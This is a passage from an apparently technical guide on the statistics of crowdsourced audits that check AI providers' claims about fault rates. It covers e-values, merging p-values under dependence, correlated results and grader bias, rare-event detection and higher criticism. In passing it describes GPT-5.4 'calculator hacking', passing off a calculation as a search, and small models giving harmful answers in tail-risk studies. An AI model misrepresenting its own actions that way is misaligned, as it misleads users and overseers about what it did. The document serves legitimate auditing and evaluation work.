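If the provider is right and α is 5%, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the audit runs. To see why, suppose the coordinator stops as soon as the stake reaches $20. None of the bets is favourable, so the average stake at the end cannot be more than the original $1. If more than one audit in 20 reached $20, the average would be more than $1.

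The coordinator can therefore check the total after every contributor and stop at any time (optional stopping). If the stake is $6 after 70 people, the coordinator can also recruit 30 more because the result looks promising, and keep multiplying (optional continuation). With a p-value, the coordinator would have to correct for the fact that the decision to continue depended on the first 70 results.

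The inequality holds as long as each new e-value is valid given the past, meaning that its average, given all the earlier results, is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The e-values don't have to be fully independent. Vovk and Wang describe a series of laboratories, each of which makes sure that its e-value meets this condition before multiplying it into the product. A contributor may therefore use the earlier results to decide to test a suspicious topic or bet on a higher fault rate, as long as the claim under test covers that topic. If nobody can confirm that the condition holds, averaging the e-values is still valid but gives much weaker evidence.

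Contributors must fix their bets before they see their own answers, and they must report the result whatever it is. If everyone who saw no faults stays silent, the e-values that arrive average 1.37 instead of 1 even when the provider is right. Thirty testers would supply about ten such e-values, typically enough to raise the stake to $20 against an honest provider.

Being able to stop at any time reduces power somewhat. In the example, if the true rate is 3%, a coordinator who checks after every contributor has a little over a 60% chance of reaching $20 by the 70th. An 80% chance requires about 100 contributors, compared with 75 for a single planned test of the pooled count. But more than a quarter of such audits reach $20 before 35 contributors have reported.

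Sokolova and Sokolov found a similar loss of power. With 20 equally spaced looks at the data, e-values had 72.3% power, while a conventional design with stricter p-value cut-offs, fixed in advance for those looks, had 86.1%. When they monitored the trial continuously, e-values had more power than the conventional design. An audit that recruits a set number of people and analyses the data on a set date should therefore use the pooled count, while one that stays open to new participants is better off with e-values.

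### What a short summary leaves out

Some contributors may be willing to send only a yes or no. The obvious question is whether they saw at least one fault. A yes multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.37 and a no by 0.81, as before. If the true rate is 3%, about 46% of contributors would say yes, so the expected gain in log evidence is

0.456 × ln 1.37 + 0.544 × ln 0.81 ≈ 0.033

per contributor. That is about three quarters of the 0.044 that a full count provides, so the audit needs about 91 contributors instead of 68.

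The wording of the question makes a big difference. The table compares several summaries of 20 answers, again for a true rate of 3%.

| What each contributor sends | Share of the expected log evidence kept | Contributors needed to match an e-value of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The number of faults | 100% | 68 |
| None, one, or more than one | 96% | 71 |
| Whether there was at least one | 74% | 91 |
| Whether there were at least two | 57% | 119 |
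| Whether their own test was significant at the 5% level (three or more) | 20% | 331 |

The method in the last row, in which each user runs a test and the coordinator counts the significant results, loses four fifths of the evidence because hardly any users reach significance alone, even when the provider is wrong. Many people would probably think of running a joint audit this way. A summary with three options keeps nearly all the evidence and is no harder to send.

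The best yes-or-no question also depends on how many queries each contributor sent. With 100 queries each, 87% of contributors would see at least one fault if the fault rate were 2%, and 95% would if it were 3%. Asking whether they saw any faults would then keep only 18% of the evidence, so the coordinator should ask about a higher number of faults.

### Testing a whole pattern of answers

So far, summaries have lost little information because the claim is about one number and only an excess counts against the provider. Other claims are about a whole distribution. In the random-choice test for resellers, for example, a substitute model may favour any of the options, and nobody knows in advance which one.

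Vuursteen and colleagues studied a standard version of this problem. Each of m studies makes n noisy measurements of d quantities, and the null hypothesis is that all d are zero. They measure the overall effect by the sum of the squares of the d quantities. Leaving out constant factors, the smallest effect that an analyst can reliably detect is:

- √d ÷ n from one study alone
- √d ÷ (√m × n) from a combination of one statistic per study
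- √d ÷ (m × n) from all the raw data

Combining p-values or e-values from 100 studies makes the detectable effect ten times smaller, while pooling the raw data makes it a hundred times smaller. This limit applies to the methods of Fisher, Stouffer and Tippett, and to products and averages of e-values. It arises because a p-value for the overall effect measures how far a study's data lie from the null hypothesis but not in which direction. Two studies that deviate in the same direction are much stronger evidence than two that deviate in opposite directions, but both pairs may have the same p-values.

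The second formula holds as long as m is smaller than about d². With more studies than that, it is better to assign each study one of the d quantities and have it report a signed result for that quantity alone. Once m exceeds d, the studies can do better still by using a shared random seed to choose one random direction along which they all measure their data. Stouffer's method then combines the results. In simulations with 20 studies, the shared direction worked best for two quantities, but adding up the overall statistics worked better for 10 or 20 quantities. When d is 1, as with a single fault rate, the loss largely disappears.

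Computer scientists have studied a similar problem called distributed uniformity testing. Each of m participants draws n samples from an unknown distribution over d possible answers and sends a short message to a referee. The referee must decide whether all the answers are equally likely or the distribution differs from that by at least ε (the sum of the absolute differences in probability). A standard conversion, noted by Acharya, Canonne and Tyagi (2019) in *Distributed Simulation and Distributed Inference*, turns a test against any fixed distribution, such as the recorded answers of a reference model, into a test of uniformity.

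Many of the tests rely on collisions, which are pairs of samples with the same answer. If all d answers are equally likely, two samples match with probability 1/d. If the distribution is at least ε away from uniform, they match with probability at least (1 + ε²)/d. One person needs on the order of √d ÷ ε² samples to have enough pairs to detect this small excess. With 10,000 possible answers and ε = 0.5, that is about 400 samples, or 79,800 pairs.

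If one person would need 400 samples to run the test, 100 people sharing the work need about 40 each, or ten times as many in total. The test relies on pairs of samples, and a pair split between two people is of no use unless someone sends their full answers. With four samples each, the group would have only six pairs per person, or 600 in all. With 40 each, it has 780 pairs per person, or 78,000 in all. In general, each of m participants needs √(d/m) ÷ ε² samples.

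*Distributed Uniformity Testing* (Fischer, Meir and Oshman, 2018) achieved this with one bit per participant. Each participant reports whether they saw any collision, and the referee counts the reports. *Can Distributed Uniformity Testing Be Local?* (Meir, Minzer and Oshman) proved that when each participant sends one bit and there are at most about d ÷ ε² participants, no rule for combining the bits can reduce the number of samples by more than a constant factor.

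They also examined the rule that the group raises the alarm if any participant objects. Each participant then needs almost as much data as a lone tester, unless the number of participants is exponential in 1/ε. A single mistaken objection causes a false alarm, so such mistakes must be very rare. Participants therefore nearly always send the same message, which carries very little information. Tippett's method had the same weakness in the fault-rate example, where only 17% of audits succeeded.

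One-bit voting is fragile in practice because the participants have to know how many of them there are, and each must draw exactly the prescribed number of samples. *Comparison Graphs* (Meir, 2020) shows that sending the number of collisions instead of a yes or no removes both requirements. The message is still only a few bits long, and if participants add a few more bits to report roughly how many samples they drew, they need only a rough idea of the size of the group. Participants can also work at different speeds. The time the group needs is proportional to 1 ÷ √(R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₘ²), where Rⱼ is the number of samples that person j draws per hour. Because the speeds are squared, one person who draws ten samples an hour contributes as much as 100 people who each draw one. When estimating a fault rate, that person would contribute only as much as ten of the others.

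If each participant has just one sample, nobody can see a collision. The referee could still test for uniformity if everyone sent their full answer. With 1,024 possible answers, that takes 10 bits per person and, for ε = 0.5, on the order of 128 people. Acharya and colleagues asked how many people it takes when each may send only b bits. With a shared random seed the number is proportional to

d ÷ (2^(b/2) × ε²)

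In one version of their method, everyone uses the seed to sort the possible answers into the same random groups and reports which group their own answer fell into. With one bit there are two groups, and a distribution far from uniform will probably favour one of them. This would take about 2,900 people in the example. Without a shared seed, their best method needed a number of people proportional to d√d ÷ (2ᵇ × ε²), or about 65,000. Later work proved that this can't be improved by more than a constant factor, according to *Optimal Private and Communication Constraint Distributed Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Discrete Distributions* (Vuursteen, 2024). A coordinator can easily publish a random seed, so there is little reason to do without one.

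A coordinator who can question contributors one after another can compare their samples without collecting all of them. In *Communication and Memory Efficient Testing of Discrete Distributions* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2019), the coordinator collects a small set of samples in full, then asks the other contributors only how many of their samples match it. If each contributor holds four times as many samples, the total number of bits sent is halved, but the total number of samples doubles.

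The benefit of a longer message depends on how many samples each participant has. With one sample each, every additional bit cuts the required number of participants by a fixed factor, so the benefit is exponential in the number of bits. Vuursteen proved that when each participant has a very large number of samples, the benefit is at most proportional to the number of bits. Adding noise to the messages for privacy also has different effects in the two cases. Vuursteen's result requires √n to be much larger than m × d × ln d, where n is the number of samples (here, queries) per participant, m is the number of participants and d is the number of possible answers. With 70 participants and 10 possible answers, each participant would need far more than 2.6 million queries. Volunteers with 20 queries each fall between the two cases, where the value of longer messages is still an open question.

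## When users' results depend on one another

The calculation for 70 contributors treats their 1,400 answers as independent. But the contributors all test the same model, often in the same week and with questions from the same forum thread, so faults in one person's answers can be correlated with faults in another's. Even very weak correlations can ruin a pooled audit, because 1,400 answers form almost a million pairs.

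### How results become linked

Contributors often send the same questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports many duplicate and near-duplicate prompts on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, within a month and between months. Some questions are harder than others, so the answers to one question tend to be good or bad together. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected about 20 answers per prompt and found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones.

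With caching, two contributors may receive the same stored answer. *MemBoost* (2026) describes a semantic cache, which stores past questions with their answers and returns a stored answer when a new question is similar enough, without calling the model. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption is growing. Prompt caching is less of a problem because it stores only the processed input, and the model still writes a new answer, but it can still affect replies. For *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), researchers sent one text 25 times in a row to an OpenAI model that turns text into a list of numbers. The replies that used the cache took about 0.04 seconds instead of roughly 0.1 and contained slightly different numbers.

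Contributors can also run into the same server fault. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from the morning of October 27, lists three parts of the API as affected at once. Anyone testing the model through them then may have seen the same problem. A faulty release can cause shared problems like this for weeks.

A shared condition can also hide a fault. While Anthropic was looking for the bug that cleared Claude Code's earlier reasoning, an unrelated change in how the product displayed that reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the company missed it even when testing external builds. More testers with the same set-up would probably have missed it too.

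Sharing a grader can also make users' results depend on one another. If every contributor uses the same AI model to check answers for faults, that model's mistakes appear in everyone's results.

Finally, contributors read each other's results. Someone who sees a post about invented legal citations may decide to ask about law too, or may judge a borderline answer more harshly. This helps the group find faults but makes its count of them unreliable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats a hundred probes from one expert, each chosen in light of the last, as a single trial. Much the same applies to a group whose members decide what to ask by reading a shared feed.

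E-values don't help if the first reports lead everyone to test a topic that the claim doesn't cover. For the provider whose model makes faults in 2% of answers overall but 5% of coding answers, e-values from coding questions alone would average 1.36 instead of 1. About 14 contributors would then typically be enough to bring the stake to $20 against an honest provider.

### Which links to correct for

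Sometimes the link between users' results is what the audit is looking for. If a provider swaps the model, everyone's answers change together, and a coordinator who corrected for that similarity would remove the evidence of the swap. To distinguish this case from a link that could cause false accusations, the coordinator can ask whether the results would still be linked if the provider's claim were true. If they wouldn't be, the link can't cause a false accusation, although it may make the fault harder to detect.

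How to treat a fault that hit every user on the morning of October 27 depends on the exact claim being tested. If the claim is "the service worked normally on October 27", the fault is what the audit is trying to detect. But for the claim "the model invents citations in 2% of answers over the year", it is a short disturbance that would dominate the count if everyone happened to test that morning.

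The same goes for prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a result from econometrics that the need for a correction depends on how the researchers drew their sample and assigned treatments. Similarity within a group isn't enough to determine whether one is needed. Repeated answers to a fixed list of 20 questions are independent data if the claim is only about those questions. But if the claim is about everything users ask, the 20 questions are themselves a small sample, and the coordinator learns little about other questions by repeating them.

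*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example from the published description of Anthropic's Claude 2. Out of 328 test prompts, four drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of those four prompts, about half the responses failed. The published count gives a failure rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and the failure rate per response can't be calculated from that count.

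### What a small correlation costs

If every pair of results has the same correlation ρ, the effective sample size of n results is

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The divisor is called the design effect. At a 2% fault rate, a correlation of 0.01 means that a fault in one answer raises the chance of a fault in another from 2% to about 3%. With 1,400 queries, even this small correlation gives a design effect of 1 + 1,399 × 0.01, or about 15, which reduces the effective sample size to about 93.

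Adding contributors hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. With 200,000 queries it is still just under 100. Part of the variation in each result is independent, and part is shared with all the others. Averaging reduces only the independent part. In this example the shared part has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the one-point gap between the two rates.

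Under a standard model in which the fault rate varies from audit to audit, a coordinator who ignores the correlation and keeps the threshold of 38 faults would accuse an honest provider in about 25% of audits instead of 4%. If ρ is above about 0.0007, no number of contributors can provide as much evidence as 1,400 independent answers.

Correlation within small groups is much less serious. If each contributor's 20 answers have a correlation of 0.05 with one another but are independent of other contributors' answers, the design effect is 1.95, and the 1,400 answers are equivalent to about 718 independent ones. Doubling the number of contributors doubles that figure.

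If all 70 contributors send the same 20 prompts, and answers to a prompt are as similar as in *Who Gets Named*, the 1,400 answers provide as much information as about 74 independent answers. Recruiting more people to send those prompts could never raise this number above 78, but writing more prompts would.

### Errors that everybody shares

A biased grader does even more damage. If it catches every real fault but also wrongly flags 1% of clean answers, a true fault rate of 2% looks like 2.98%. The false flags alone create almost exactly the discrepancy the audit is looking for. The coordinator would accuse an honest provider about three times in four with 1,400 answers, and almost every time with 14,000, because collecting more answers reduces random error but not the grader's bias.

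Using several graders only partly solves this, because AI graders tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges choose the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten gave about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three gave as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

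Hossain and colleagues also show that this can change a test's result. In one set of experiments, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs of responses, giving 1,000 votes. A test that counted every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. A coordinator who has ten graders mark each answer should likewise count each answer as one observation.

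*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges on the main task. Under the formula used for that estimate, adding more similar judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Human annotators shared fewer errors than the judges did.

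Repeated judgements from the same grader are even less independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge each item ten times. On the set of items that was half right and half wrong, the ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors in juries made up of copies of one model had correlations of up to 0.97, and that a jury of five was hardly more accurate than a single juror.

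It helps to check the grader against answers whose status is already known, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. The coordinator can mix answers known to be clean in with the real ones. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of clean answers, 299 of them give a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong flag, but estimating the error rate well enough to subtract it takes many more.

### Rules that are valid under any dependence

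A significant result from Fisher's or Stouffer's method may mean only that the contributors weren't independent. Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, point out that these methods test the hypothesis and the independence assumption together, and that a single set of p-values usually can't show which one failed.

Multiplying e-values has the same weakness. Suppose 15 contributors copy the same 20 prompts, a cache gives all of them the same 20 answers, and one answer is faulty. Each contributor has an e-value of 1.23, and the product is about 24. This overstates the evidence because it counts the same 20 answers 15 times. An honest provider would have at least one fault in such a batch 33% of the time, so the false alarm rate is 33% instead of 5%.

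The 15 e-values average 1.23, which measures their combined evidence. Averaging is valid however the results depend on one another, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. If each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so does their average. Vovk and Wang prove that no other rule that treats all contributors alike and is valid under any dependence can produce a larger e-value from the same e-values, except when the result is 1 or less and so is no evidence against the null hypothesis.

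This safety greatly weakens the combined evidence when each batch is small. In the running example, if the true fault rate is 3%, the product for 68 contributors is typically about 20, but the expected average is only 1.11 however many people join. An average can't exceed its largest value, so it could reach 20 only if at least one person's evidence reached 20 alone.

Averaging is more useful when several analyses use the same large dataset. Suppose five graders each mark all 1,400 answers, and the resulting e-values are 40, 30, 25, 8 and 2. Their average is 21, which is still strong evidence. Averaging avoids counting the same answers five times, but it doesn't correct for a grader who flags too many of them.

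*Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) observes that p-values are easy to merge when independent and hard to merge when dependent, while the reverse is true of e-values. Even the plain average of p-values isn't a valid p-value. Suppose two p-values add up to exactly 0.10 whenever either is below 0.10. Each is still evenly spread between 0 and 1, as it should be, but their average is 0.05 in 10% of cases, and a valid p-value would be that low in at most 5%. Doubling the average gives a valid p-value for any number of p-values and any dependence, as *Testing with p*-values* (2020) notes.

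Other averages need other multipliers. The geometric mean, the basis of Fisher's method, must be multiplied by e (about 2.72). For K p-values, the smallest must be multiplied by K, and the harmonic mean by a factor that grows roughly like the logarithm of K. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares these rules with their counterparts for independent p-values. For 70 contributors and a 5% false alarm rate, the paper's formulas give the following cut-offs, below which the coordinator rejects the provider's claim.

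| Summary of the 70 p-values | Cut-off if they are independent | Cut-off under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.443 | 0.025 |
| Geometric mean | 0.300 | 0.018 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| Smallest | 0.00073 | 0.00071 |

Protecting against dependence between users' results greatly weakens a test based on the mean p-value but barely weakens one based on the smallest. Neither test would help much in the running example, where the smallest p-value is rarely small enough and more than half of the p-values are 1.

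One compromise is Rüger's rule, which multiplies the k-th smallest of K p-values by K/k. For the median, this means doubling it. Hommel's rule does this for every k, takes the smallest result, and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K to correct for choosing the smallest. With 70 p-values, this factor is 4.8. Vovk and colleagues improved on Hommel's rule, but they also proved that no valid rule that treats all p-values alike can give a smaller result than Hommel's rule gives before multiplying by this factor.

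### When the coordinator knows where the links are

Coordinators usually know something about how the results are linked, such as which users shared a grader or tested on the same day. They can sort the results into groups that are independent of each other, average the e-values within each group, and multiply the averages. In *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis*, Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026) similarly recommend multiplying across independent datasets and averaging across hypotheses. They warn that e-values have only moderate power unless the samples or the effects are large.

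In the running example with groups of ten, if the results within each group turned out to be independent, the e-value would reach 20 after about 32 groups, or 320 people instead of 68. If the results within each group were identical, it would take 68 groups, or 680 people.

A coordinator who works with counts can use clustered standard errors instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for tests of language models:

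SE = √[SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of answers, each s is an answer's score (1 for a fault and 0 otherwise), and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers in the same group. If answers in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for this dependence by resampling whole groups instead of single answers.

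These methods need many groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50, and says that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate give false alarms 8 to 12% of the time. Seventy contributors are enough if each is a group, but grouping by five graders or seven test days gives too few groups.

Repeated prompts can reveal how strong some of the links are. If p is the fault rate and q is the chance that two answers to the same prompt are both faulty, then

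ρ = (q − p²) ÷ (p(1 − p))

Suppose the coordinator sends 700 prompts twice each and the fault rate is 2%. If the answers are independent, the expected number of prompts with two faults is about 0.3. A correlation of 0.258 raises that to 3.8, so a correlation that strong would probably show up. A correlation of 0.01 raises it only to 0.4, which is impossible to tell from 0.3. Zhang and Martinez show that when an AI grader's accuracy is unknown, separating the correlation from the error rates generally takes at least five judgements per item.

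A shared cause that affects every user's results is even harder to measure. If a server problem raises every user's fault rate by one percentage point for the whole audit, the data look just like those from a model with a higher fault rate. To distinguish the two, the coordinator has to compare results across different days, graders or sets of prompts.

Some links between users' results are harmless or even useful. Dealing prompts from a single pool without repeats creates negative dependence, because a contributor who gets many hard prompts leaves fewer for the others. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2024) shows that products of e-values remain valid under a broad form of negative dependence that includes sampling without replacement. Simes's test, which is Hommel's rule without the extra factor, also nearly keeps its guarantee, with a false alarm rate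 of at most about 5.6% at a nominal 5% level.

### Preventing links in advance

Preventing links between results is usually easier than correcting for them. The coordinator should draw each contributor's prompts at random from a large pool and use each prompt only once, which also makes it less likely that a cache will return the same answer twice. Rewording a few templates is a poor substitute. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, the effective sample size is only about 29% of the number of prompts, so 1,400 prompts would provide about as much information as 410 independent ones.

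Comparisons between two models are an exception, because it is better to send both models the same prompts so that a hard prompt counts against both. *Who Gets Named* found that sharing prompts made these comparisons more precise.

Answers should go to graders at random, so that no grader's habits affect one group of contributors more than others. Mixing different kinds of grader helps somewhat because it makes them more independent, but it doesn't always make the panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel's effective size rose from 1.9 to 3.8 judges, but the larger panel was slightly less accurate than the three strongest models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

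If the claim covers several months, the tests should be spread over those months at random times. If it covers one release, the tests should all be run at the same time. Either way, contributors should submit their results before they can see anyone else's. The coordinator can still keep a private running total of the e-values and stop when it reaches 20.

No design can remove the dependence that comes from testing one service over one period with one definition of a fault. If something unusual affects the service throughout the audit, it affects every result. The coordinator may want to detect exactly that kind of event. But a one-month audit provides only one month's evidence about how the model normally behaves, however many people take part. Getting more evidence requires another audit at another time, preferably with a definition written by someone else.

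## Behaviour that is rare or affects only some users

In the running example, everybody has the same chance of seeing a fault, and the fault is common enough for 70 people to see dozens of cases. Many of the behaviours that worry people most are rarer or affect only some users. A model may do something dangerous in one answer out of 100,000, whoever is asking, and the coordinator then needs enough answers to catch a single case. A model may also work well for nearly everyone but badly for a few users because of their account type, their region, an experiment by the provider or a faulty server. The coordinator then needs to notice a few contributors whose results are much worse than the rest, and an average over all contributors can hide them.

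### The same small risk for everyone

If a behaviour occurs in a share r of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent answers is

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers, 1,400 queries have only a 1.4% chance of producing it at least once. A 95% chance takes about 3 ÷ r queries, where r is the behaviour's rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For this behaviour, that means 300,000 queries, or 15,000 contributors sending 20 each. A failure that occurs once in ten million answers would take 1.5 million contributors.

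With 100,000 queries, the group would see the behaviour once on average, but 37% of the time it would not see the behaviour at all. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gets this wrong in a footnote about a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer. It approximates the chance of at least one harmful answer in a day as 1, but the chance is 63%.

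Angell and colleagues showed how much a single sample can miss by putting 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo 3 7B 0.3%. With 10,000 answers per request, the share that drew at least one harmful answer rose to 74% for Llama and 17.9% for Olmo. The true figures may be lower, because an automatic judge marked the answers and even one wrong flag per 10,000 would inflate the results considerably. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so the r in the formula is an average over whatever the contributors ask.

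Developers can measure small risks with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that misbehaves often, sample from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how probable it is under the real model relative to the unsafe one. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as probable under the unsafe version, it counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. This let them estimate risks of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how likely each query is to produce the behaviour and extrapolates from the riskiest queries. This allowed forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as had been tested. Contributors can't use the first method on a closed model because it requires the model's weights. To use the second, they would usually have to repeat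 each query many times.

A group can still detect when a provider has badly underestimated a rare behaviour. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.4 passes off a calculation as a search, was about 21 times too low. With 8,500 answers from 425 contributors, a group would have about an 80% chance of seeing at least two cases, if its members recognised them. If the forecast had been right, the chance would have been only about 1%.

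Grading is difficult when real cases are this rare. If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 answers, the coordinator expects three cases in 300,000. An automatic grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean answers would add 300 false ones. People can reread 303 answers, so the false flags are only a nuisance. Missed cases are worse, because nobody rereads the answers that the grader passed. A grader that misses half of the real cases doubles the number of queries needed.

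### What zero sightings prove

The rule of three also gives a 95% upper limit on the rate after n clean answers, which is about 3 ÷ n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no complications. The paper gives it for n above 30, and warns that a complication absent from a series may still happen later. In an audit, 1,400 clean answers give an upper limit of 0.21%, or about 1 in 470. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean answers.

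The limit means that if the rate were higher than 1 in 100,000, a run of 300,000 clean answers would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1 in 100,000. How much the run should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. A person who was 90% sure that the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers, and otherwise thought that it never occurs, would still be 31% sure after the run. If they had instead been evenly split between a rate of one in a million and never, the run would only lower their belief that the behaviour occurs from 50% to 43%.

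For this reason, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all available information about the likely rate instead of reporting a cautious upper limit, which can mislead people who use it in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose a group checks 1,400 answers for ten different faults and finds none. The upper limit for each fault is 0.21%, and adding up the ten limits gives 2.1%. But none of the 1,400 answers had any of the ten faults, so the limit for all ten together is also 0.21%.

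### A few users with a much worse service

Suppose that 1% of contributors see faults in 30% of their answers, while the other 99% see faults in 2%, the rate the provider states. Nobody knows which contributors are in the 1%, including the contributors themselves. Similar differences occur in other markets, such as in Instacart's price tests, where shoppers saw different prices for the same groceries.

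If 1% of users have a fault rate of 30% and the rest have a rate of 2%, the average is 2.28%. To detect that small excess over 2% with 80% power, the coordinator needs about 980 contributors with 20 queries each. A calculation that uses only the scatter expected from an honest provider gives about 770 contributors, but the power would then be only about 72%. The true scatter is larger because the total number of faults depends heavily on how many affected users happen to join.

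Looking at individual contributors works much better. Someone with a 2% fault rate has only a 0.06% chance of seeing four or more faults in 20 answers, while someone with a 30% rate has an 89% chance. If the coordinator rejects the provider's claim when at least two contributors see four or more faults, the test reaches 80% power with about 315 contributors and a false alarm rate below 2%.

A cut-off of five faults does better still. An unaffected contributor reaches it in about one in 26,000 batches and an affected one in 76% of batches, so one contributor who reaches it is enough to reject the claim. The test then needs 210 contributors and has a false alarm rate of 0.8%. The number of contributors can't fall much further, because it takes about 160 to have an 80% chance that even one is affected. The rule of three applies to people here, as it did to answers. More queries per person wouldn't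 help, since a tester who sends 6,000 queries from an unaffected account will still find nothing wrong.

E-values can do the same job if the coordinator bets that each contributor has a 1% chance of being affected:

e = 0.99 + 0.01 × (likelihood ratio of 30% against 2%)

A contributor with no faults reduces the stake by 1%, one with five faults multiplies it by about 50, and one with six multiplies it by about 1,000. With 275 contributors, the stake reaches $20 at least 80% of the time, and the coordinator can stop as soon as it does.

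Tests that look for extreme individuals can easily give false alarms if contributors ask about different things. The honest provider's model makes faults in 5% of coding answers and 1% of chat answers. If half of 300 contributors ask only about code, there is a 32% chance that at least one of them sees five or more faults. This is another reason to draw everyone's prompts at random from one pool. A contributor with a suspicious count can also run a second batch while somebody else sends the same prompts from another account. If the account is the cause, the first person will probably see four or more faults again and the second person almost certainly won't. If both do, the prompts are probably the cause.

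### Higher criticism

The cut-off of five faults was the best choice because the example specified how many people were affected and how badly, but a coordinator usually doesn't know either of these things. Higher criticism tries all the cut-offs and corrects for having done so.

It goes back to a story by the statistician John Tukey, which Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, retell. A young scientist runs 250 tests and is delighted that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed a second test, of whether the number of significant results is itself surprising:

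√250 × (11/250 − 0.05) ÷ √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ −0.4

The score measures, in standard deviations, the surplus of significant results over the number expected by chance. Tukey suggested that a score of 2 or more would show that the tests as a whole had found something. The young scientist's score is negative.

Donoho and Jin's version doesn't commit to the 5% level. The coordinator sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest. For the i-th smallest, p₍ᵢ₎, the coordinator asks how surprising it is that i of the N results are at least that extreme:

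score = √N × (i/N − p₍ᵢ₎) ÷ √(p₍ᵢ₎ × (1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

The coordinator computes this score for each p-value in the smaller half and keeps the largest. The table shows how this works for 300 contributors, using the average number expected at each cut-off.

| Faults in 20 answers | Contributors expected if the provider is right | Contributors expected if 1% are affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 99.7 | 101.7 | 0.2 |
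| 2 or more | 18.0 | 20.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 or more | 2.1 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 or more | 0.18 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 5 or more | 0.01 | 2.3 | 21 |

The affected contributors add two or three people to every row. They are hard to notice in the first row, which includes a hundred other people, but easy to notice in the last, which includes almost no one else.

The largest of many scores will often exceed 2 by chance, so the method needs a higher threshold than Tukey's. In Donoho and Jin's simulations, that threshold was 4.8 for 1,000 tests and a 5% false alarm rate. They often recommend ignoring p-values below 1/N, because one extremely small p-value can dominate the score. The threshold for this variant is 3.2. It would be a bad choice here because anyone with four faults has a p-value below 1/300, so it would ignore the people the method is meant to find.

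For results with so few possible values, the coordinator should keep all the p-values and find the threshold by simulating an honest provider. One contributor with five faults brings the higher criticism score to about 9. With 300 contributors, this happens in about 1% of audits of an honest provider, so the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is at most about 9. If 1% of users are affected, a score this high occurs in 90% of audits. Higher criticism therefore has at least 90% power in this example, and nobody has to guess the right cut-off.

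The method relies on very small p-values being accurate. When Donoho and Jin applied it to gene activity in leukaemia patients, the standard calculation gave an overall p-value of about 0.00005. Shuffling the data to see what chance would produce gave about 0.01, 200 times larger. Both are significant, but a coordinator about to accuse a company should trust the shuffled figure more.

### The detection boundary

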